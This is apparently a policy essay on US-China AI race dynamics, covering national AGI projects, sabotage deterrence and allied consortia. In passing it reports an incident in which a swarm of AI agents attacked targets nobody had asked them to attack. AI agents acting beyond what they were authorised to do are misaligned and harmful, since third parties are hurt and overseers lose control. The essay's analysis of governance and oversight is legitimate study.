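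The other problem is that a country can seek independence in chips without racing to AGI. Chan testified to Congress that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, but that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) likewise describes a response built on models that need less compute, better software and chips that comply with the export rules. The export controls have clearly strengthened China's drive to secure its own chip supply, but there is much weaker evidence that they have made its leaders try to reach AGI first. Still, a domestic chip industry would make a later Chinese push for AGI cheaper and harder to stop.

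Friendly states have reacted to dependence too. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration announced caps on chip exports to most countries, including NATO members such as Poland, but its successor dropped them before they took full effect. The following month the European Commission launched InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large AI data centres. That August, South Korea chose five domestic teams to build national models. Governments often call such programmes "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a foreign company or government can't switch off. Washington's temporary restriction of Fable 5 in 2026 must have strengthened the case for them. These programmes spread their money over many users and purposes, and they look more like insurance against a cut-off than attempts to beat the American companies to AGI. Such insurance makes coming second less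 bad for a state, so it could even reduce the temptation to race.

### Who promoted the race

American companies have also shaped what rivals hear about American intentions. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the companies cited competition with China to argue for policies that suited them. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would cause America to fall behind Chinese competitors. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America had to win "the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir, which made similar arguments, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

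The story that China is locked in a race to superintelligence has been used to support quite different policies. Under President Biden it helped to justify export controls, and under President Trump it became an argument against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents that, in comments on the government's AI plan, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030, while Anthropic and Google also pointed to foreign competition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that American-associated actors almost entirely constructed the story. Much of Transformer's account is based on his research with colleagues.

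The claim that China is competing in AI can be true even if American companies profit from making it, and Chinese officials and executives didn't need Silicon Valley to tell them so. China's government announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion yuan in investment, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. When Elon Musk predicted in June 2026 that a Chinese company would match Fable by early 2027, the head of Zhipu answered that it wouldn't take that long.

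Both sides can be largely right, because they are often talking about different things. China and the United States are plainly competing over chips, models and customers. The claim that the Chinese state is trying to reach superintelligence before America is stronger, and the research gives good reason to doubt that such an effort was under way when the American companies began to warn of it. The research can't show what Beijing would do if AGI looked close. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the winner-takes-all view has taken hold in Washington and raises the risk of conflict, including over Taiwan.

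*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that if the idea of an AI race takes hold, China could feel compelled to race even if it isn't racing now. Chinese officials can read American advertisements and congressional testimony. A company that looked merely commercial becomes more alarming when its chief executive says that the country with the best AI will dominate the others. Such statements make a rival expect a worse outcome from coming second, which offsets some of the reassurance it gets from being sold the company's products.

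### The companies ask for a slower pace

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later if necessary, not a commitment to do so. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they admitted no laboratory was in a position to ease off alone.

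In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement outright. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. He set out three steps:

1. Each leading company admits outside evaluators who have the access of an employee and can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
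2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded favourably. Amodei said that pacing didn't mean halting training. The proposal also came with conditions about China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* says he supports restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft of models, and measures against distillation. Amodei wanted democracies to have as large a lead as possible so that they would have time to be careful.

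Washington can reasonably see this as a way to make caution practical, but to Beijing it looks like a plan to keep China behind. The Chinese foreign ministry complained of fearmongering and "vicious competition". In the state-run Global Times, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cited Chinese experts who thought that both the American supporters and opponents of slowing down wanted to contain China. A state newspaper isn't a neutral source, but it does show what the government wants people to believe. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, similarly said in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that Beijing viewed calls for a slower pace as an American attempt to assert technological dominance.

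The US may also never feel that it meets Amodei's condition, which is that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models trail on most tests, but people who fear losing point to China's electricity or its engineers. Qian thinks neither matters much over the period of a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as America but lacks the chips to use it for AI, and of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

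ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that America could slow down and lose less of its lead than many people assume. If the Institute for Progress is right that a sixteenfold advantage in compute is worth 13 months, and each of the four doublings is worth about the same, then giving up half of its compute would shorten America's lead by roughly three months. By this rough arithmetic, even a large cut need not hand China the lead. Delaying releases might shorten the lead even less, because if American companies held back their models for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from them. ChinaTalk concludes that America could regulate its companies even without an agreement with China. China would slow down because it had less to copy, not out of goodwill, and might respond by investing more in its own research.

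### A promise from a company

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight. They also promised controls to stop their systems hacking in unintended ways. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes a line that leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later.

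Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor and sets no standard testing method. Basu (2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and self-police in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

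A foreign government would see a bigger gap in the agreement. The executives promised to keep their systems under control, but the reported terms don't limit how fast they may go or what America may do with the result. A Chinese official could trust that promise and still fear an American AGI. Trump gave China more reason for fear at the signing when he said that whoever wins superintelligence wins and that there would probably be no second place. In terms of the decision rule, he was telling China that its payoff for coming second would be close to zero.

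A promise about speed would be harder for a rival to trust. Amodei's embedded evaluators could help verify such a promise, and by November Anthropic had begun working with some embedded evaluators. Banks already accept resident supervisors of this kind. But the evaluators would report on American companies to an American or Western audience, and China would have to trust their reports. They also couldn't vouch for work the government had moved into classified facilities.

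A company also cannot make promises on behalf of its government. In 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI alleged in an open letter that the US Department of War was pressing AI companies to give up ethical limits. Anthropic had refused one arrangement, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that OpenAI and Google were negotiating to accept it. One company's refusal may therefore do little to reassure a rival state if another company will do the work. Companies also influence the government. PPC Land reported that, after industry objections, the White House cut the review period in its June order on new models from a proposed 90 days to 30. A foreign observer might conclude that the companies can resist a safety rule more easily than a demand from the military.

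Legislation would be more convincing, because it would bind every company at once and foreigners could read it. In November, Amodei (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*) proposed a law that would require embedded evaluators and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also said that authoritarian states must not build AI first and continued to support export controls. Even if Congress passed such a law, China would see America making its lead safer without offering to share what the lead produced. Congress could also repeal the law. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China.

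Some useful restraint doesn't require a promise from either country. Matt Sheehan, also of the Carnegie Endowment, suggests that each country reduce the dangers of its own AI because its security depends on doing so, whatever the other does. That could prevent accidents in both countries, but neither would know what would happen to it if the other reached AGI first.

The most credible offer a company can make to a rival state is one it can't take back, such as publishing a model's weights. Foreign governments that already have the model don't have to trust the company's future management or the next American president. But terrorists and criminals can get the model too, and it will probably be out of date within a year, while the company remains free to keep the next one to itself.

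## A national project modelled on the Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) contains the most direct official call for an American AGI project. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study how economic ties with China affect American security. The report's first recommendation is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, and all 12 commissioners approved the report. They define AGI more strictly than most authors do, as a system that is at least as good as people at every kind of thinking and would outdo the best human minds at every task, which comes close to superintelligence.

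Under the plan, the executive branch could sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI equipment a DX rating, the highest priority for US defence orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. Companies would still build the AI, but with public money and priority access to scarce equipment. Tong and Martina (2024) noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategies.

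### The case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a fuller argument earlier in 2024 in *IV. The Project*, an essay from Situational Awareness. Much of the essay is a forecast. Aschenbrenner thinks officials won't leave superintelligence to start-ups once they believe it is near, and he expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He doesn't think this requires formal nationalisation. The government could deal with the merged laboratory much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

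His main practical reason is the risk of theft. He doubts that any private company could withstand Chinese intelligence services working at full strength, so a company's lead might last only until somebody copied its weights. A government could vet the researchers, watch them constantly, restrict their freedom to leave and physically defend the data centres.

A country whose lead is safe from theft has time to be careful. Aschenbrenner wants America to have a clear lead that gives it "breathing room", and to be able to use part of that lead to solve safety problems. He imagines officials who get ambiguous warnings about their next system and consider delaying it for three months, just as they learn that China has stolen the weights. The delay would use up a quarter of a secure one-year lead, but it might use up the whole lead if a rival already had the weights. Competing companies would find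 the same delay harder, because each would need the others to wait too.

A large lead might also discourage the rival, since a state with almost no chance of catching up has little reason to try. Aschenbrenner would also have the leading state offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with other countries, including some non-democracies, and promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on military uses. In the decision rule, the lead would lower a rival's chance of winning (p) and the offer would raise its second-place payoff (B), both of which favour staying out.

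China might not believe the offer, and the offer may not even be meant for China. Elsewhere in Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner describes the project as a race against authoritarian powers and expects its director to have to fend off all-out Chinese attacks. The offer is more plausible for countries such as Brazil or India, which have less reason to see themselves as the project's target.

### The project as seen from Beijing

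Aschenbrenner's project would set off a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and provoke a response, even though he presents it as defensive. He expects superintelligence to make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. He worries about stealthy drones that could destroy nuclear weapons before launch, and he wants to be ready to stop hostile states from using superintelligence. Chinese planners would see that America could pose all the same threats to China.

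A public commitment to the project would make this worse. When companies build AGI, Beijing can hope that they mainly want customers. A programme that Congress funds explicitly for "racing" would weaken that hope, as would a DX rating, which by definition marks a defence priority. The commission also recommended tighter export controls and a task force on limiting China's access to advanced technologies, so a Chinese official reading the list would see a plan to speed up American development while slowing China's.

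In the same report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission warned that Xi Jinping's concentration of power had increased the risk of miscalculation. It thought that probably nobody could dissuade him if he decided on a step that risked a catastrophic conflict. An American race to AGI would give him many opportunities to miscalculate.

Once the project was under way, secrecy would add to the alarm. Outsiders can now test American models on release and estimate how far ahead the United States is. If the best researchers moved to a classified site and the releases stopped, China could still count chips and measure the electricity supply, but it would know much less about what the researchers had produced. Its officials would have to consider that the Americans might be almost finished, and cautious ones might plan for that case even if most of the evidence pointed to a slower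 programme.

Secrecy would also end distillation, because Chinese companies can't train on the outputs of a model that nobody outside the project may use.

Whether the project would discourage a rival depends on how much it reduces the value of coming second. The rival in the earlier example expected a payoff of 100 for winning and 60 for coming second. It stayed out because its programme would cost 15 and it had a 30 per cent chance of winning. If a national project convinces it that coming second will be worth nothing, the advantage of winning grows from 40 to 100, and the rival builds if its chance of winning is above 15 per cent. The project would have to halve the rival's chance to keep it out. If the rival expects coming second to mean losing its independence, and values that at −100, it builds if its chance is above 7.5 per cent. These values are illustrative.

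A Manhattan Project for AGI might not give America the lead. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, warn that it could start a militarised race with China in which success depends on building data centres and power plants quickly. China planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035, and was adding electricity generation five times as fast as America. Chessen and Martell accept that export controls give America a clear advantage in compute, but think China can partly offset this with older chips and greater efficiency. That advantage may matter more than electricity over the next year or two, but a national project could last much longer.

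Chessen and Martell would model a national AGI programme on Apollo. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4 per cent of American output a year, or about $100 billion today, but Apollo was public and civilian. Their programme would spread AI through schools, hospitals and small businesses, fund safety research, and include diplomacy with China. They think AGI will be more like a general-purpose technology than a weapon whose mere existence decides a war.

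Openness would help, because China could see more of what the project was doing. But Apollo was also a race against the Soviet Union, and its rockets and guidance systems had military uses. Chessen and Martell present their plan as a way to reach the Trump administration's goal of global AI dominance. Even if Chinese officials believed that America would pursue dominance peacefully, they might still worry about what it would do after achieving it.

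### Acquiesce, agree or coerce

Belfield lists three ways a rival can respond to a leading project: acquiesce, agree or coerce. A rival can also race, possibly while trying one of the others.

Acquiescence means letting the project finish and accepting the result. A state might choose this if it had little chance of catching up and believed it would be safe and reasonably prosperous in second place. Many middle powers would probably acquiesce in an American project because they have few alternatives, but China has its own nuclear weapons and a much larger AI industry. China would also be accepting a disadvantage with no obvious end. A state with weaker conventional arms can hope to catch up later, but one that expected superintelligence to make a rival's lead permanent would have only a few years to object.

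An agreement would give the rival something in return for its restraint, such as limits on the project or a share of what it produced. The leading state has the most reason to offer good terms early, while its success is uncertain. But it may be reluctant, because the project's supporters will have told voters that victory is possible. The rival may wonder whether the winner would keep its promises once nobody could enforce them.

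Coercion covers everything from trade restrictions and threats to cyberattacks and war. A project that leaves its rival with little to hope for from second place gives it more reason to attack as well as more reason to race. Suppose the rival values a world without AGI at 50 and second place at 0, and the leading project will succeed unless somebody stops it. An attack with an even chance of stopping the project is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25 to the rival, which attacks if it expects to lose less than that from retaliation. If second place were worth 30, the same attack would be worth only 0.5 × (50 − 30) = 10. The rival may attack even if it has no realistic chance of winning the race.

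### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) argues that a state trying to get a monopoly on superintelligence would invite its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and builds a strategy around this possibility. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Two months before the paper appeared, Alexandr Wang had told President Trump in a newspaper advertisement that America must win the AI war.

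Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would have two reasons to interfere with a national AGI project modelled on the Manhattan Project. If the project succeeded and its owners kept control of the system, every other state would be at their mercy. If the owners lost control, the system could endanger everyone. A rival would therefore want to stop the project whether or not it expected the owners to keep control. They think that advocates of such a project wrongly assume that China would wait for either outcome without interfering.

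"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff in which rival states can sabotage each other's AI projects, and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin with espionage and covert tampering with a training run. It could then launch cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling systems and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. If each side knows that the other can do this, neither has much to gain from racing for dominance.

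Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep the standoff stable by making clear which projects would provoke an attack and how it might escalate. They also propose placing data centres away from cities, so that a strike needn't kill many civilians, and using inspections to show that ordinary AI work is not a bid for a monopoly.

The threat works only if states can detect such a bid in time. This is harder than recognising a missile launch, because a data centre training a superintelligence may look from outside much like one serving customers or training an ordinary model. The decisive advance could also be a better algorithm, which needs no new building. If AI systems did most of the research, the last stage might take weeks, and a rival that waited for clear evidence could be too late. Acting on weak evidence, however, might lead it to attack a harmless data centre. More intrusive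 inspections would reduce both risks, but states that trusted each other enough to allow them might be able to agree on restraint directly.

Even a well-timed attack may only cause delay. Engineers keep copies of model weights, and a government that expects sabotage can spread its work over several sites or put it underground. The rival might then have to attack repeatedly, each time against a better-defended target. Delay still has some value, particularly if the two sides use it to negotiate. But a state that expects sabotage also has reason to hide its work, disperse it and finish early, all of which make the next attack harder to calibrate.

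Escalation is the more serious problem. Under the sabotage regime, a state has to act before the harm occurs, based on an estimate of what its rival is about to achieve, whereas under nuclear deterrence it threatens to retaliate after an attack and never has to do so if the threat works. A Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Texas would be an attack on American soil, whatever China's reasons, and the US government couldn't be sure that the attack would end there. Even a cyberattack on a power station might look like the first move in a war.

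These objections count more against the claim that mutual threats of sabotage would keep the peace than against the warning to advocates of a national project that a rival might attack. Hendrycks and colleagues could be wrong about the first and still be right about the second, because the warning only requires that leaders in Beijing take the possibility of permanent subordination seriously and think they have some chance of preventing it.

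### Merging the Western laboratories

One common version of a national project would merge the leading Western laboratories. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* leaves open how such a merger would affect China. The effect depends on how large the American lead is, how secure the model weights are and how alarming the merger looks.

Forethought treats the size of America's lead as the main influence on racing, because a longer lead would give America time to pause. But it might also make China cut corners to catch up, as the laggard does in Roussel and colleagues' model, unless the lead became so large that China gave up.

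Security determines how much of the lead is real. Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead, but China has a 50 per cent chance of stealing the weights and erasing the lead. On average, America can then count on only six months. If the merged project used government protection to cut the chance of theft to 25 per cent, the average would rise to nine months, even if nobody built anything faster. But a merger would also make the weights more valuable to steal. If China responded by putting its best spies on the project and raised the chance of theft back to 50 per cent, America would be where it began. (These figures are invented.)

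Forethought thinks that one project would be harder to steal from than several, mainly because it would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them. A very large project could lose some of this advantage, since each additional employee and building gives spies another way in. China might also attack earlier, before the new defences were ready. If the projects merged, smaller states and criminals would probably find theft harder, but China has the skill to keep trying and would have the motive. A merger might therefore do more to stop AGI spreading to many countries than to keep it from China, the most important rival in the race.

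A government could get some of the same protection without merging the companies. It could set strict security standards for all of them or provide the security itself, and companies that expected huge profits from AGI would have reason to comply. China would still notice the extra security, but would find it less alarming than a single state laboratory.

How much the merger alarms foreign governments would depend partly on what happens to the companies' customers. Competing companies have to sell good products to keep up with each other, while a single project could hold back its best system without losing business to anyone. This lowers the payoff foreign governments can expect from coming second. Forethought suggests that many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them, and that the project could publish its capabilities and risk assessments. It proposes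 these measures mainly to prevent a dangerous concentration of power within America, but they could also reassure foreigners. However, they would depend on policy, which a government can change more easily than competing companies can stop competing.

The note concludes that a merger is probably a bad idea, mainly because it would concentrate so much power, but stresses that this conclusion is very uncertain.

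### Takeovers in simulation games

No government has yet nationalised a leading AI laboratory, so some researchers have turned to role-playing. In Intelligence Rising, a game about AI's future, participants play governments and AI companies, mainly American and Chinese, and choose policies and research over several rounds. Facilitators decide what follows from these choices. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years.

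Races made the games unstable, and players struggled to reconcile the aims of companies with those of their governments. A government that takes over a laboratory removes that conflict, but the rival team then faces a state instead of a company. Players reached international agreements, but these were often fragile. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, which fits the concern that a national project would attract more determined thieves.

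The games can't show how much a government takeover by itself adds to a race, because nobody ran matched games that differed only in whether a government took control. The same tensions that led to a takeover could also have led the other side to speed up. The designers also decided in advance that AI would become extremely powerful during the game, and the facilitators' judgments shaped what happened next. Players don't answer to an army or a central committee, and they know the game will end the same day. The games are more useful for finding moves that planners may have overlooked than for estimating how likely those moves are.

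### How far the two governments have moved

Two years after the commission's recommendation, Congress had not funded an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The commission's 2025 report called for a sweeping initiative to keep America ahead of China in another field, quantum technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

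The American programme that sounds most like a Manhattan Project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) says that America is in a race for global technology dominance and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order is about using AI for science. It directs the Department of Energy to combine supercomputers, government datasets and AI models in one secure platform, and to apply them to at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. It doesn't mention AGI, and it directs officials to look for opportunities to collaborate with foreign scientists.

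The Genesis Mission's work has since spread over many small projects, with 297 in the first year according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). In an interview described in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), the mission's director, Darío Gil, spoke of building an "Internet of Science". A country trying to win a secret race to AGI would be more likely to concentrate its best people and chips on one system.

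The budget is also small for a project of national urgency. Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* noted that the order set no budget. A year later, FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reported commitments of more than $5 billion from about 15 federal agencies and $2.5 billion from industry, much of it as compute and access to models. At the Manhattan Project's rate of spending, adjusted to today's economy, $7.5 billion would last less than a month. Both houses of Congress had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee's draft bill would cap Genesis work across three of the department's offices at about $468 million. Gil told FedScoop that funding limited the mission's impact.

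Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, five days after the White House accord with the AI companies, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists the other members as the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the head of the government's personnel office. The force coordinates federal policy and consults groups including consumers and religious organisations. As Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* explains, it isn't a research laboratory, and its first task is to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. The report, due in early February 2027, could recommend a national project, but the force can't build AGI with its current staff and powers.

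Who leads the force still matters to a rival. A foreign government would have drawn a different conclusion if Trump had chosen a scientist or a consumer regulator to run it. Clayton also told the Wall Street Journal that the risk of not being first was high, which is very close to the reasoning that makes a state race.

Other changes have mostly been in vocabulary. An executive order told the federal government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official language. Under guidance to the Marine Corps, the new term covers the same technologies, so it doesn't mean AI far more capable than people. In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* quotes its chief giving the aim as "decisive military superiority across every domain", but the office's programmes and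 contracts continue as before. The Department of Justice has a Super Intelligence task force that coordinates investigations and prosecutions, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

American readers can probably tell that this is rebranding, but a Chinese analyst would have to explain to superiors why a country with a Super Intelligence Force under its intelligence chief and a Super Intelligence Office in its defence ministry has no superintelligence project. The analyst might get it right, but reporting a threat would be safer for their career. America may therefore be provoking some of the fear that a national project would cause while doing little to speed up its own AI.

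Washington has more control than before over model releases and chip sales. Aschenbrenner expected a national project to grow out of contracts and voluntary mergers more than outright seizure, so these powers could be early steps towards one. But the leading laboratories are still separate, competing companies, and private investors still pay for most of their work, so two of the main ingredients of his project are missing.

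As far as public evidence shows, China has no national AGI project either. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot still release rival models under their own names. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argued that China deliberately distributes open-weight models to make the world depend on them, with the backing of state policy and capital. The report comes from American politicians who want to counter Chinese AI, so it isn't neutral. Even if they are right, giving models away looks very different from a Manhattan Project, which would keep its best work secret.

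Beijing, like Washington, could run a secret programme alongside the public ones. But the programme would need a large number of advanced chips, which would have to come from the same scarce supply that Zhipu and Moonshot depend on for their next models.

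## A joint project among allies

An American national project would alarm China and leave friendly governments with little say over a technology they might soon depend on. Supporters of an allied joint project think sharing the work with those governments could ease both problems. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge and the philosopher William MacAskill worked out the most detailed designs. Both designs would exclude China at the start and keep the US government in charge of most decisions, but MacAskill's would let the allies block the biggest ones.

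### A partnership modelled on a fighter jet

The F-35 programme has three tiers of partner countries. Those that pay more get more of the technology, better chances for their companies to win subcontracts, and earlier access to the aircraft. Belfield thinks an AI project could follow this pattern. Allies would contribute money, chips, researchers or energy in return for limited access, while the United States would have first use of the best systems. He considers giving every member a veto, an equal vote, or a vote weighted by its funding, but thinks each option risks gridlock or the United States being outvoted. The data centres would be in the United States, guarded by American security agencies.

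The project would begin with a pilot. Since companies have usually reserved the current generation of chips, the governments would commit to buying the next generation, build a data centre and train one leading model. If the pilot worked, they would repeat it at a larger scale every year or two. Later, chipmakers would sell their best products to the project first, and perhaps to nobody else. Belfield doesn't propose banning private companies from training the largest models, but without those chips they would have to join the project or train smaller models.

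Belfield compares his partnership to a private project and a national one. The table shows how he ranks the three on each of seven properties.

| What the project should be | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-adversarial | Allied | Private | National |
| Peaceful | Allied | Private | National |
| Hard to misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Legitimate | Allied | National | Private |
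| Safe | Allied | National | Private |
| Secure against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Feasible | Private | National | Allied |

A "non-adversarial" project avoids a harmful race, and a "peaceful" one avoids serious instability or war, which might begin because another state saw the project as a threat. The allied project ranks first on both criteria, the private one second and the national one last. On feasibility, private development ranks first because companies are already doing it, and the allied project ranks last.

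These ranks are one author's judgements, and they don't show how far apart the options are. Most of Belfield's argument compares an allied project with a purely American one, so it gives less support for ranking the allied project above private development. Companies sell to customers in many countries, while the allied project might eventually buy up all the best chips, so a Chinese official could reasonably rank the companies as more peaceful.

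Belfield also expects the allied project to have a clear lead, which would reduce its own need to hurry. But China might respond by going faster, as it might if American laboratories merged.

### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill published his plan, "Intelsat for AGI", with Forethought in January 2026 and named it after the satellite consortium. The project would have nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are included because they are essential to the chip supply chain. Taiwan is just as essential, but MacAskill leaves it out to make it easier for China to join later.

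The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train leading models of their own. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Only countries would vote, in proportion to their equity.

Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These include which company builds AGI, what limits to place on the system's goals, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights.

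The allies would get most of their power from the rule that six of the nine founders must agree to a deployment, since any four allies could block one. The two-thirds vote might not protect them at all. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, and the project counted only voting shares, the American 52 per cent would become 52/77 of the total, or 68 per cent, enough to win the vote without any ally. The draft treaty attached to the plan mentions only the two-thirds vote, so an ally would want to add the founders' rule before signing.

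Members would also agree not to train frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty would require the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ calculations, about 50 times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. The member would also have to accept checks that its model wasn't gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. With approval, a member could still train a large model for uses such as medicine or weather forecasting.

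Forethought suggests that the joint project do training runs three or ten times as large as anyone would otherwise attempt, to get decisively ahead. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, because he thinks a project without close competitors could stop when its systems became dangerous. His plan would end the race among the project's members but could leave outsiders further behind.

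MacAskill only tentatively prefers this plan to well-regulated private development. He worries that an international body would be bureaucratic and concentrate power. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which collects the plan and related notes, describes most of the work as unfinished research that the organisation doesn't intend to continue.

### What the members give up

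Most allies would give up little by promising not to build AGI alone. Suppose a country such as South Korea has a 5 per cent chance of building AGI first, and values first place at 100 and second place at 20. An independent programme would be worth 0.05 × (100 − 20) = 4 to it, much less than the likely cost. The country would have stayed out anyway, so its promise would barely slow the race.

The allies could do more as a group. Suppose, again with invented values, that eight of them together have a 25 per cent chance of winning, and that each values a shared success at 80 and an American success at 20. A joint programme without the United States would be worth 0.25 × (80 − 20) = 15 to each member, so they would go ahead if it cost each of them 5. To remove their reason to build, Washington would have to raise the value each ally expects from an American success to at least 60. An allied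 project can therefore prevent a second Western programme, but only if the allies believe that their share is worth a great deal.

They have several reasons for doubt. The Forethought series says that the allies would have meaningful influence over only a small number of decisions, and that the United States would "call the shots day to day". In ordinary times, that might be an acceptable tradeoff for speed. But if AI began to improve itself quickly, daily choices about the pace and direction of research could matter as much as the formal vote on deployment.

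The allies would also have the least power to enforce their rights when they most needed them. MacAskill's interim treaty would last until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever came first. The allies would then negotiate a permanent treaty with the United States, which might have become far more powerful by then. MacAskill also worries that the United States might seize the data centres once they had produced AGI, so he proposes giving the founders kill switches and splitting the encrypted weights among them.

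The partners in Belfield's design would have weaker protection. They could complain or leave. Leaving early would hurt the project, because they would take their money and perhaps their chips with them. If they left after the system was finished, they would lose access to it, while the United States would keep it because it would already be on American soil.

eva b, writing on the forum LessWrong, calls this kind of bet the "Vassal's Wager": a middle power allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the superpower will respect its sovereignty after winning. The bet may still be sensible. Japan already relies on America for its defence, and a few votes in an American project would be better than none. But a government that joins for this reason has accepted a weak position without feeling reassured, and might keep some AI capacity at home in case the bet goes wrong.

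### How allies could threaten to build alone

The allies might get better terms from Washington if they organised first. Forethought wants a small group of democracies to form a coalition and then negotiate as one. The coalition's strongest threats would involve chips. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that make the most advanced chips, and suppliers could refuse to sell to America or offer to sell to China instead. The coalition could also ban its citizens from working on American projects.

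Another threat is an "Airbus for AGI", named after the aircraft maker that European governments created to compete with the American company Boeing. The allies could start their own AGI programme, and MacAskill imagines them threatening to cut corners, race faster or sell the model weights to China. They could also buy as many chips as possible and promise to use them only in a joint project.

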